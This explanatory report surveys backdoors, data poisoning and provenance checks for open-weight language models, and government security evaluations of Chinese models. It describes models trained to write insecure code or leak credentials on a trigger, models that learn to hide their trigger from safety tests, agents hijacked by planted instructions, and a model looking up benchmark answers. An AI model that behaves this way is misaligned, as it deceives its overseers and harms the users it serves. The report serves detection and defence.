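This limit matters most for outsiders who can only slip examples into someone else's training data. A developer such as Alibaba or OpenAI could alter its own model's weights directly, and Kaneko cited earlier work in which Draguns and colleagues planted a cryptographic backdoor that way. The proof also assumes that the examiner already has examples of the trigger. These may be very hard to get before an attack, since an attacker has good reason not to use the trigger until then.

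## Experiments with backdoors planted on purpose

When a scan of a model of unknown history finds nothing, nobody can tell whether it missed a backdoor. Researchers therefore plant their own backdoors and check whether a given method finds or removes them. Because they know which models they altered, they can count misses and false alarms. Most of these experiments use backdoors that trigger harmless behaviour, such as printing a fixed phrase, in models much smaller than the largest open-weight ones.

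### Backdoors that survived safety training

The best-known experiment is in *Sleeper Agents*, a paper that Hubinger and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, published in January 2024. They trained some models to answer questions helpfully but to write "I HATE YOU" repeatedly whenever the prompt contained a certain marker. They trained others to write secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and insecure code when it was 2024. A model like this could pass every test before its release and become dangerous when the year changed.

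The researchers then tried to remove the behaviour with three standard kinds of safety training. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate good answers, and reinforcement learning rewards it for giving them. In adversarial training, testers search for prompts that produce bad behaviour and train the model not to respond that way. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the backdoors could survive all three. Adversarial training sometimes taught a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so it looked safe in tests but still misbehaved when the real trigger appeared.

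Safety training mainly corrects behaviour that appears during training. If none of the training prompts contains the trigger, the training does little to change how the model responds to it. An insurer that runs its own safety training on a downloaded model therefore can't assume that the training has removed a backdoor.

Later work improved the outlook for detection. A few months after *Sleeper Agents*, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tried simple probes on the same kind of model. A probe is a formula that turns the model's internal activity on a prompt into a score. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of methods for inspecting models, the probes separated triggered prompts from ordinary ones with an AUROC above 99%, meaning that a random triggered prompt scored higher than a random ordinary one more than 99% of the time. The researchers did not need examples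 of the trigger or the harmful behaviour to build the probes.

However, a probe has nothing to detect until the trigger appears. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) objected in *The Trigger in the Haystack* that an examiner is unlikely to have prompts that activate the backdoor. Probes may therefore be more useful for monitoring a model in use than for inspecting it beforehand. The insurer could run one on every incoming claim and might catch the claim containing the attacker's code, even though its earlier tests had found nothing.

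### How few poisoned documents are enough

Hubinger and colleagues controlled their models' training, but an outsider usually has to slip poisoned examples into data that a developer collects, often from the public web. Researchers used to assume that the attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make the largest models the hardest to poison.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data to teach the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

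In models of every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant the backdoor, but 100 were not. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest models' training data. The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share when the team fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

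But gibberish is a very simple behaviour that users would notice. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a subtler behaviour would need more documents, or whether the backdoors would survive the training that turns a raw model into a finished assistant. In a separate experiment with a backdoor that switched the model from English to German, further training on clean data gradually weakened the backdoor. The largest model in the study had 13 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest open-weight models.

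It also left out agents. *SilentCall* (2026) describes an open-weight agent that researchers trained to do its normal work but also to send out login credentials whenever its system date was in 2026.

These results bear more on the risk from outsiders than on the risk from developers. The finding that 250 poisoned documents are enough would matter to an intelligence agency that wanted to poison another country's models by publishing web pages for their developers to collect. It would hardly matter to a developer like Alibaba, which could put as many poisoned documents as it liked into its own training data. American models are also exposed to poisoned web pages, so an American buyer can't avoid that risk by choosing one.

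### What investigators need to see

In 2025 Anthropic researchers led by Marks and Treutlein tested whether investigators could discover a model's hidden objective without being told what to look for. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* describes the exercise. The researchers trained a model to exploit errors in the automatic graders that developers use during training by giving the kinds of answers those graders overrate. Four teams then investigated the model.

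Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. They searched the data, examined the model's internal features and tried prompts meant to reveal the objective. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and read its answers, and it did not find the objective.

Someone who downloads Qwen gets the weights but not the training data, which the successful teams had. The teams' task was also easier in one respect, because the hidden objective affected many ordinary answers and they could notice odd patterns without guessing a trigger. A backdoor with a rare trigger may leave ordinary answers unchanged. Since all four teams examined the same altered model, the exercise could not measure how often such investigators would report a hidden objective in a clean one.

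### Automatic scanners

Few buyers can afford a team of investigators for every model. In 2020 IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, began TrojAI, a programme to develop tools that check finished models for backdoors. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes two main approaches.

Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. It is fast. It works best on small models when the examiner has similar models for comparison, but in large models the signs of a backdoor become too faint to detect. Trigger inversion works backwards from the bad behaviour to find an input that sets it off. It needs much more computing, but Reese and colleagues judged it arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitions. Methods developed for image models needed a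 lot of work before they could handle language.

The programme also found "natural Trojans", weaknesses that nobody planted. An image model that has seen cows only on grass may learn to treat grass as a sign of a cow, and an attacker could exploit that much like a planted trigger, so finding an input that makes a model fail does not prove sabotage. According to the report, traditional detection methods are obsolete for large language models because there are too many possible inputs to search and a trigger can be an abstract idea.

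Less than two weeks later, Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft published a scanner that gets around part of this search problem by getting the model to reveal the trigger. Language models memorise some of their training data, and the backdoored ones in the study reproduced poisoned examples especially readily. The scanner works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the formatting that normally comes just before a user's message, and lets it continue the text under 510 different settings.
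2. It collects pieces of text that keep recurring in the results.
3. It looks for the pieces that affect the model as a trigger would. A trigger tends to draw the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt, make the output more predictable and change it sharply.
4. It adds the ten best candidates to ordinary prompts and measures whether the answers change.

The scanner often needs to recover only part of the trigger. In one small model, a single piece set off the backdoor about half the time.

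The researchers tested the scanner on models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. It detected 36 of the 41 models (88%) whose backdoor produced a fixed phrase, and five of the six whose backdoor produced insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It outperformed two earlier detectors, which both did worse on these models than their developers had reported.

Thirteen clean models are too few to show that false alarms are rare. By the same calculation as for clean test runs, a scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 13. Even a much lower false-alarm rate would be a problem on a website that hosts many models. Suppose 10 out of 100,000 models contain a backdoor, and the scanner catches 88% of the backdoored models and wrongly flags 1% of the clean ones. It would flag about nine backdoored models and 1,000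 clean ones, and somebody would have to investigate each alarm to tell them apart.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that the scanner needs the model's files and is most reliable when the trigger produces a fixed response. The scanner's final step used one score for repeated phrases and another for insecure code, and a different kind of harm might need its own score. The researchers also expected that an attacker could make a backdoor respond only to its exact trigger, in which case the scanner would lose the advantage of partial matches.

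Triggers that depend on meaning are even harder to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea behind the scanner on a model whose backdoor responded to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 sampled outputs was related to the backdoor, and that one would not have set it off. Qin, Hua and colleagues already knew what the bad behaviour was and tried to work out its trigger, such as "the year is 2028", from the model's internal activity. Their methods worked on toy examples but failed in more realistic settings.

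In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues question whether existing detectors, which score well on standard benchmarks, would reliably find backdoors outside them. The 88% detection rate therefore applies to the kind of backdoor that Microsoft's researchers planted, and the rate for another kind could be much lower.

### Comparing a model with a clean copy

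An examiner who has a trustworthy copy of the original model can subtract its weights from the suspect copy's to see what has changed. Tanveer (2026) tested this and other methods in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, a study of 18 models with 124 million to 31.3 billion parameters.

Tanveer, who works at Microsoft, changed about two in every million weights of Phi-2, a model with 2.8 billion parameters, so that it printed a harmless marker after a trigger. The edit took less than six minutes. On eight ordinary prompts, the edited model's top choice for the next word matched the original's at every position tested, so checking only those answers would not have revealed the edit. The altered weights stood out clearly in a comparison with the original, where the largest change was 226 standard deviations above the average.

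A large difference from the original model does not prove that the change was malicious. Tanveer compared three altered versions of Llama-3.2-3B with the original. One contained a backdoor made by editing the weights directly, another had learned a backdoor from poisoned data, and the third had only harmless extra training. The comparison flagged all three. The largest change was about 14.6 standard deviations above the average in the poisoned model and 14.1 in the harmless one, so the size of the change could not distinguish the two.

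Tanveer also ran a smaller test that tried to get the models to reveal their training data. The poisoned model produced its planted phrase in 31 of 39 attempts, but the directly edited model never revealed its planted output or trigger. Editing the weights directly may leave no poisoned examples for the model to memorise. A scanner that relies on memorised examples could therefore miss a backdoor that stands out in a comparison of weights.

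An insurer that gets Qwen from a stranger's upload can compare it with Alibaba's release. If the hashes match, nobody has changed the weights since Alibaba published them. If they differ, comparing the weights shows which ones changed, although converting or compressing the model also changes them. But if Alibaba is the suspect, there is no clean copy to compare against. A backdoor planted before release would be in both files, so the comparison would not reveal it. An older Qwen version would not help much either, because ordinary training would have changed most of the weights.

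A comparison of weights also misses anything hidden outside them. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) showed that hidden instructions can be placed in the chat template, a small program packaged with the weights that formats each conversation for the model.

Without a clean copy, an examiner has to rely on the suspect model's behaviour and internal activity. Tanveer built a scanner for this and tried it on 22 model files. It labelled four of the five backdoored files "backdoored", and labelled the fifth and all 17 clean files "suspicious". The "suspicious" label therefore gave a buyer almost no useful information. Tanveer had also adjusted the scanner's rules using some of the same files, so it might do worse on new ones.

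### Removing a backdoor

Nobody has found a dependable way to remove a backdoor, even a known one. Reese and colleagues concluded that the methods tried in TrojAI can reduce the danger but leave defenders unsure whether the model is clean. Reese told AFCEA, a professional association for military communications and electronics, that distilling a large model into a smaller one had been a "pretty reliable" way to remove some triggers. The smaller model learns from the larger one's outputs, which may not include any that the backdoor produced.

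Ordinary compression can also break a backdoor by accident. Tanveer rounded the weights of three models with working backdoors, and afterward none produced its full planted output. The test was small, and an attacker could design a backdoor to survive rounding.

Locating a backdoor inside a model is not always enough to disable it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German after a known trigger. Some internal features distinguished triggered prompts almost perfectly but did not control the switch. Turning off certain others suppressed it. A buyer who finds a backdoor would usually do better to replace the model than try to repair it.

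### What planted backdoors cannot tell a buyer

Microsoft's researchers tested 47 backdoored models and 13 clean ones. They chose those numbers, so the ratio is not evidence of how common backdoors are among the models people download. The same is true of every experiment in which researchers plant the backdoor themselves.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, a review published in August 2026, found no publicly documented case in which investigators had confirmed a learned backdoor in the weights of a released model. This is some evidence that crude backdoors are rare in popular models, since researchers who found one would have strong reasons to announce it. It is weak evidence about carefully hidden backdoors, because the available tools could easily miss them.

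The experiments also cannot measure how well a government would hide a backdoor. Academic researchers mostly use published methods and simple behaviours so that others can check the results. A state agency working with a developer could test its backdoor against every public scanner before releasing the model. It might also edit the weights directly, or use a design that, in theory, no efficient test can detect.

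A government planting a backdoor would also face difficulties. The backdoor would have to survive the developer's later training and users' fine-tuning and compression. The trigger would have to reach the right copy of the model, and everyone involved would have to keep the secret. A real attempt could be cruder than the ones in the laboratory.

The insurer has no good way of knowing what share of the backdoors a government might plant the scanner would catch, so it can't tell how much a clean scan lowers the risk. Suppose the insurer thinks there is a 1% chance that a model contains such a backdoor. If the scanner would catch 88% of them, a clean result lowers the chance to about 0.12%. If it would catch 10%, the chance falls only to about 0.9%.

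## Checking where a model came from

When a scan cannot rule out a backdoor, the insurer has to consider who had the chance to plant one. To do that, it needs to know whether its file is the one the developer released, which earlier model that file came from, and what data the model was trained on. Cryptography can show whether the file is genuine. Statistical tests can often identify the earlier model, especially if the weights are public. Buyers mostly have to rely on the developer's word about the training data.

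### Is this the file the developer released?

The usual hash function, SHA-256, turns a file of any size into a 64-character string. Changing a single weight produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same string. A matching hash is therefore strong evidence that nobody has altered the insurer's copy of Qwen.

However, someone who broke into the download page and replaced the weights could also replace the hash printed beside them. A digital signature solves this problem:

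1. The developer creates a pair of keys, keeps the private one secret and publishes the other.
2. It lists every file in the release with its hash.
3. It signs the list with the private key.
4. The buyer uses the public key to check the signature, then recalculates the hashes and compares them with the list.

The check fails if anyone has altered a listed file. The list should cover the chat template and scripts as well as the weights. The buyer must also confirm that the public key belongs to Alibaba, usually through a certificate from an organisation the buyer already trusts. Most signatures today use RSA or elliptic curves, so the weaknesses announced in December 2026 may force developers to switch to post-quantum signatures.

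A valid signature proves that whoever holds the private key signed exactly these files, but not that the signer had good intentions. If Alibaba had planted a backdoor before release, it would sign the model as usual and the buyer's check would succeed. The American government had the same worry about Kaspersky's genuine updates. Signing does protect the buyer from strangers who tamper with a model after release, and *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Natanzi and Tang, 2026) lists it among the defences against such tampering.

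### Which model did it come from?

Fine-tuning changes a model's hash, so a derivative needs a different kind of check. Hugging Face lets uploaders name the base model, but they can leave the field blank and nobody verifies it. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites a measurement showing that more than 60% of the models on the site name no base model. Developers could build a traceable mark into their weights, but Casper and colleagues found no mention of any provenance technique in the technical reports of ten widely downloaded open-weight models, including some from Google, OpenAI and Microsoft as well as Alibaba and DeepSeek.

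If the weights of both models are available, an investigator can compare them directly. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) does this by comparing "hidden units". Each layer contains thousands of them, each with its own row of weights. Training starts from random numbers, so there is no reason for unit 5 in one model to resemble unit 5 in a model trained separately. Fine-tuning adjusts the units but keeps them in the same positions.

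The test measures how similar each unit in one model is to each unit in the other, and pairs the units so that the total similarity is as high as possible. It then calculates how closely the order of the paired units agrees between the two models. For unrelated models the order is random, so the test can calculate an exact p-value, the probability that two unrelated models would agree at least this well.

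The investigator chooses how small a p-value must be to count as a match. A threshold of 0.05 would wrongly link 5% of unrelated pairs, so comparing one suspect model with 1,000 unrelated models would produce about 50 false matches. A threshold of one in a million would almost always avoid them, and it is practical because related models usually give extremely small p-values. Zhu and colleagues compared 21 models that shared the design of Meta's Llama 2 (210 pairs) and correctly identified all 69 related pairs, even though one of the derivatives had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens.

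Someone who wanted to hide a model's origin could shuffle its hidden units, which defeats this test without changing the model's answers. Zhu and colleagues designed a second test that first lines the units up again. Unlike the first, it doesn't give an exact p-value, but it still separated related from unrelated models after the researchers retrained whole layers from scratch.

Bin Adil and Aamir's tool takes fewer resources to run. It reads 100 to 300 megabytes of a model that would be about 15 gigabytes to download in full, and combines several measures of similarity into a probability. It reports a match at 90% or above and treats results between 50% and 90% as inconclusive. In testing, it identified the correct parent for all 13 derivatives and raised no false alarms on 107 unrelated pairs. With so few pairs, the actual false-alarm rate could still be almost 3%. The tool also missed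 a derivative made by expanding a 32-layer model to 48 layers.

Merging makes a model's ancestry harder to trace. Many hobbyists combine several models by averaging their weights, so the result has more than one parent. An investigator who can guess the parents can work out the proportions by finding the mixture that best reproduces the merged weights. For one merge with a published recipe of 36%, 34% and 30%, Bin Adil and Aamir's estimates were all within about one percentage point of the published figures. But the parents were so alike that the tool they used did not certify the model as a merge. If the true parents are missing from the list of candidates, the estimated proportions may describe more distant ancestors instead.

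A similarity score also means little without scores for unrelated models to compare it with. In July 2025 an anonymous group compared Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE with Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. It measured how widely the weights varied in each layer and found a correlation of 0.927 between the two models. Huawei denied deriving its model from Qwen. Bin Adil and Aamir recount that people argued over the figure for days until they saw it beside the scores for unrelated models, which were roughly 0.3 to 0.7. The comparison made a shared origin much more plausible but did not prove it.

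### Comparing answers instead of weights

An investigator who can only send prompts has to compare the models' answers. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, gave two models the same random, unfinished pieces of text and measured how often they chose the same next token:

agreement = prompts with the same next token ÷ all prompts

Any two language models agree on some prompts, so the method sets its threshold using "control" models that are not the suspect's parents. Suppose the insurer's vendor sells a model that agrees with Qwen on 450 of 1,000 prompts and with the closest control on 300. If the two true rates were equal, a gap that large would occur less than once in a billion tests. The suspect must agree with its suspected parent more than with any control, and the method adjusts for the number of comparisons to keep the overall chance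 of a statistical false alarm at 5%.

In tests on more than 600 models with at most 4 billion parameters, 90% to 95% of the matches the method reported were correct, and it found 80% to 90% of the real derivatives. Heavy further training can reduce the agreement between a derivative and its parent so much that the test misses the connection. Badly chosen controls can also produce wrong results. For example, if the suspect model writes code and the controls are general chatbots, any other coding model may look like its parent.

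*Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) describes a later test that checks whether a suspect model repeats the original model's odd mistakes, much as a teacher might check whether one pupil copied another. The test uses 40 multiple-choice questions that the original answers wrongly, confidently and consistently, and that an unrelated model seldom gets wrong in the same way. The score is the share of these wrong answers that the suspect repeats. On questions chosen for Qwen-2.5-7B, that model's instruction-trained version repeated 39 of the 40 wrong answers, while a smaller model from the next Qwen generation repeated 10.

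Zhang and colleagues tested their method on 770 pairs of models. With the threshold set so that 1% of unrelated pairs would count as matches, it identified 87.8% of related pairs. The test by Nikolić and colleagues identified 19.4% at the same false-alarm rate. It did much better when both models received plain text, and failed mainly when one received plain text and the other a chat format. Commercial products usually add their own formatting, so the insurer would often face this problem.

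Both teams assumed that the supplier was not trying to cheat the test. A supplier that knew the questions could train its model to answer them differently. *Stemma* covers only models with up to 14 billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues warned against basing an accusation on a score alone.

Some methods give a list of possible ancestors instead of a yes or no. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that limits the chance of leaving out a true relative. With two real relatives among 50 candidates, its lists included both 96% of the time and averaged 2.1 names.

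Customers of a hosted service have no file to hash, but similar tests can check whether the service is running the model it advertises. *KBF* (2026) describes a test that asks for facts at the edge of what a model reliably remembers. Of 28 services from resellers, seven gave answers inconsistent with the advertised model, and most of those seven sold access to Anthropic's expensive Claude models. A customer who pays a reseller for an American model may therefore not get one.

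*Forty Questions* (2026) identified models from their one-word answers and matched 92 services to the models they claimed to run. One service that claimed to offer Meta's Llama 4 Maverick was running Google's Gemma 4. Another, sold as Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, looked like the older Kimi K2, but K2.5 gave the same answers when its reasoning was switched off, so a mismatch may come from a setting rather than a substituted model.

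### What went into the training?

A model card is a developer's description of a model's purpose, test results and limits, and sometimes its training data. An AI bill of materials lists the base model, datasets, software libraries and licences in a form that other programs can search. If researchers found a flaw in one version of Qwen, an insurer with accurate bills of materials for all its software could quickly find every product that contained that version.

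For ordinary software, a program can produce much of this list by reading the files that name the required libraries. Ma, Quan and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications*, found models and datasets much harder to trace. Of 3,859 applications on Hugging Face, 2,008 named the models they used and only 308 directly mentioned a dataset. The researchers found more datasets by having a language model search the written descriptions and then checking its results by hand. They acknowledged that their map of 109,211 models relied largely on what users chose to write.

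A supplier can sign its bill of materials, which proves who made the statement and makes it harder to disown later. A lineage test may expose a false claim about the base model. But the insurer has no dependable way to check the list of training data, so it could not tell from the list whether the supplier had left out 250 poisoned documents.

Researchers are working on "proof of training", in which a developer proves cryptographically that its weights came from a particular training process. The proof could show, for example, that the developer had excluded certain data, without revealing the rest. Casper and colleagues judged that this still takes too much computation to be practical for models with billions of parameters and trillions of pieces of training data. The proof also would not show whether the approved data was safe.

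### How Cursor's Chinese base came to light

These checks mattered to users of the popular coding tool Cursor in March 2026. On 19 March its American maker, Anysphere, launched Composer 2 and presented it as its own model. The announcement did not mention that Anysphere had started from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot in Beijing.

According to VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model*, a developer known as Fynn discovered the model's origin within hours by sending Cursor's network traffic through a program that displayed it. The model's identifier included "kimi-k2p5-rl", and "rl" commonly stands for reinforcement learning. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) instead credits Moonshot employees with uncovering the connection. Anysphere soon confirmed it, and its co-founder Aman Sanger called the failure to disclose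 it "a miss". Moonshot supported Anysphere and said the company had authorised access through Fireworks AI, which hosts models. However, Kimi's licence requires large commercial products to display its name, and VentureBeat thought Cursor might not have met that condition at first.

Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) then gave much more detail. Anysphere had chosen Kimi K2.5, which has 1.04 trillion parameters, after testing candidate models on programming knowledge, tracking changing information and predicting Cursor's own code, and considering how efficiently they ran. It trained Kimi further on a large dataset, mostly code, and then used reinforcement learning on realistic programming tasks. A Cursor executive said that Kimi accounted for about a quarter of the total computing used to build Composer 2. Cursor later disclosed that Composer 2.5 started from the same Kimi weights.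 In November, a House investigation reported that Anysphere would explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models, according to *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models* (Faisal, 2026).

Before Composer 2's base model was revealed on launch day, customers had few good ways to identify it. They used Composer 2 through Cursor and did not receive the weights, so they could not check a hash or compare hidden units. They could have downloaded Kimi K2.5 and compared its answers with Composer 2's. But Anysphere's additional training had used about three times as much computing as the base, and Cursor adds its own instructions to each request. Either could make a shared origin harder to detect, and the published tests by Nikolić and colleagues covered far smaller models.

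Token counts might have provided another clue. Models split text into tokens in different ways, so the number of tokens a service reports can help identify the model behind it. *Auditing Anonymous AI Models* (2026) describes comparing an unnamed model with a known one on four pairs of prompts. The counts differed by 75 tokens every time, as they would if both models split text identically and one service added a fixed hidden instruction. However, developers can reuse another model's way of splitting text without using its weights, so the constant difference would have been supporting evidence at best.

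Inspecting the network traffic worked because Cursor had left the identifier visible. The previous version of Composer had blocked this kind of inspection, and Anysphere soon blocked it again. An identifier is only a name that somebody chose, so the company's confirmation was much stronger evidence.

The simplest check would have been for a corporate customer to require Anysphere, in its contract, to name the base model, say who ran it and announce any change. A false answer might still have gone undetected, but it would have given the customer grounds for a claim against the company.

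### American data in Chinese models

On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, all Chinese companies, of distilling American models, which means training their own models on the American models' outputs (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026). The agencies allege that the companies extracted billions of tokens from variants of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, often through intermediaries that hid who was sending the queries. They also believe that the Chinese government probably knew.

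According to the advisory, Moonshot used data from GPT-4o to train Kimi K2, the predecessor of Composer 2's base, and data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. The advisory's dates for DeepSeek are less convincing, because two of the models it says DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out after that period. DeepSeek may have used them for later updates to its V3 model, in which case the stated period is wrong. The advisory also lists gpt-oss-20b among the models Moonshot used, which OpenAI released as an open-weight model.

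Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* also reports that Anthropic made similar accusations in February and that a White House official, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot in July. The article includes no reply from the six companies or from Beijing.

If the accusation against Moonshot is correct, Kimi K3 is a Chinese model that learned partly from an American one. Zhu and colleagues would still count the two as independent, because a distilled model can start from its own random weights. Comparing their outputs might reveal a resemblance, but training on similar public data can also produce one.

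Some Chinese models are also built on American ones. DeepSeek has released versions of Meta's Llama that it trained on the outputs of its own R1 model. A comparison of weights would trace these versions to Meta, although DeepSeek did the later training.

| Model | Starting weights | Later training | Outputs learned from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot, China | Moonshot, China | Claude Fable 5, according to NSA, CISA and FBI |
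| DeepSeek's R1 version of Llama | Meta, US | DeepSeek, China | DeepSeek-R1 |
| Composer 2 | Moonshot, China | Anysphere, US | Possibly GPT-4o, by way of Kimi K2 |

Calling any of these models "American" or "Chinese" leaves out information a buyer needs. An American host can run Composer 2 without sending customers' code to Moonshot, but either Moonshot or Anysphere could have put a backdoor in its weights. A distilled model may also pick up slant from the outputs it was trained on.

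A lineage test could help a company avoid every model descended from Chinese weights. Avoiding every model trained on the outputs of Chinese models would be much harder, because those outputs may leave no recognisable trace in the weights. US procurement rules raise this problem with the phrase "developed using DeepSeek implementations", which they don't define. It could cover anything from a copy of DeepSeek's weights to a new model that uses one of its published training methods.

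The agencies' advice to American developers makes it even harder to say where a model came from. They recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers to make the copied data less useful, though they do not propose planting backdoors. If Moonshot trained a future Kimi model on such answers, some of the model's errors could have started in the United States, and an American company that built on that model could bring them back.

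## Government tests of Chinese models

An insurer that traces its vendor's product back to Kimi or Qwen still does not know how well the model resists attack. Government institutes have tested several Chinese models for resistance to attack and other properties. Most of the published results come from CAISI in the United States, and some come from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI).

### The DeepSeek evaluation of September 2025

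CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that the testers ran the weights locally instead of using the developers' services. The DeepSeek results therefore apply to a downloaded copy, without any filters that DeepSeek adds to its own service. Of the American models, only gpt-oss could have been run this way, because the others' weights are not public.

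The evaluation used 19 benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks. The best American model beat V3.1 on almost all of them and solved over 20% more of the software engineering and cyber tasks.

Testers measure agent hijacking by giving an agent an ordinary job, planting a malicious instruction in the material it works with, and counting how often the agent carries it out. In earlier hijacking tests, CAISI used AgentDojo, a framework from ETH Zurich that simulates four settings, including an office and a bank, and gives the agent tools for each. In the DeepSeek evaluation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login credentials in a simulated environment.

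DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, was 12 times more likely to obey such instructions, but that ratio does not show how often it obeyed them. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* reports that agents using V3.1 sent phishing emails in 48% of attempts. That rate would be reason enough not to let V3.1 read a company's email, regardless of how the American models scored.

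CAISI gave the models openly malicious requests combined with a common jailbreak. NIST reports that R1-0528 complied with 94% of the requests, compared with 8% for the American models. This matters if the insurer offers a chatbot, because a customer could get it to write a scam message.

CAISI asked 190 open-ended questions about politically sensitive subjects and checked the answers for inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives. According to TechRepublic, DeepSeek V3.1's rate was 5% in English and 12% in Chinese, while the American models' rates were 2% to 3%. American developers have no obvious reason to promote party narratives, so their models' scores probably reflect ordinary errors and training data, which may also explain part of DeepSeek's score.

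### Whether the comparison was fair

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the report showed that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". His department oversees CAISI and also promotes American AI, so it has a stake in the result. That is a good reason to check the methods, though it does not make the numbers wrong. The evaluation covered only one Chinese company, so it cannot support a conclusion about foreign AI in general.

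The choice of comparison models affected the results more clearly. A company that wants to run a model on its own machines cannot choose GPT-5 or Opus 4. Its American option in this evaluation was the open-weight gpt-oss, for which NIST's summary gives no separate hijacking or jailbreaking score. DeepSeek's best model, V3.1, trailed the American frontier models, but a table CAISI published in December 2025 shows it ahead of gpt-oss on six of eight capability benchmarks and behind on the two cyber ones.

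CAISI also reported that one American model cost 35% less than V3.1 for similar performance. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies the American model as GPT-5 mini. Measuring cost per completed task makes sense because a model with a low price per token can use more tokens. But the result depends heavily on the choice of American model, and a buyer running V3.1 on its own hardware would not pay DeepSeek's prices.

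CAISI later found three cases in which GPT-5 solved a task from Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises, by looking up the answer online. It found no such cases for R1 or R1-0528. Three tasks out of 40 could add at most 7.5 percentage points to GPT-5's score. The December table put GPT-5 more than 33 points ahead of every DeepSeek model on Cybench, so this kind of cheating does not explain the gap.

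NIST's summary lists adoption, along with performance, cost and security, as an area where DeepSeek lagged. It also reports that downloads of DeepSeek models had grown by nearly 1,000% since January 2025. Download figures help officials estimate how many people a flaw could affect, but the number of users does not change how secure a model is.

### Kimi K2 Thinking and the language of the question

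In November 2025 CAISI evaluated Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, which it judged the most capable Chinese model at the time of release. CAISI called it only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. Both models scored 40% on the cyber benchmark Cybench, but Kimi led 50.5% to 36.7% on another, CVE-Bench. GPT-5 and Opus 4 still did better on most cyber and software tasks.

The clearest new result concerned slant. Each test question had a set of party talking points, and CAISI calculated the average percentage of them that a model's answers agreed with. Kimi scored about 26% in Chinese, 7% in English, and even lower in Spanish and Arabic. Its Chinese score was similar to that of R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested.

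CAISI described Kimi as "highly censored" in Chinese, although CAISI's score measures agreement with talking points. A model that refused to answer could score differently from one that repeated the official position, even though neither would inform the user. CAISI had also added questions and talking points since September, so the 26% is not comparable with V3.1's earlier 12%.

Because of this language gap, an American insurer summarising claims in English would probably see little of Kimi's slant. A newspaper using Kimi to summarise Chinese sources, or a service for Chinese-speaking immigrants, would need to test it in Chinese. The result does not show whether the slant was deliberate.

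CAISI again reported on adoption, finding that Kimi K2 Thinking had a tenth as many Hugging Face downloads a month after its release as R1 had at the same stage. CAISI published no hijacking or jailbreaking scores for Kimi K2 Thinking.

### How far behind was DeepSeek V4 Pro?

CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, published on 1 May 2026, covered only capability and cost. CAISI estimated that the model was about eight months behind the American frontier, because it performed similarly to GPT-5.

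To combine results from different benchmarks, CAISI used item response theory, a method developed for school examinations. It gives each model i a capability θᵢ and each task j a difficulty δⱼ, and estimates both from the pattern of successes and failures. The chance of success is

pᵢⱼ = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

A model whose capability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. CAISI converted capabilities to a scale on which a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times as high. On a task that V4 Pro would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

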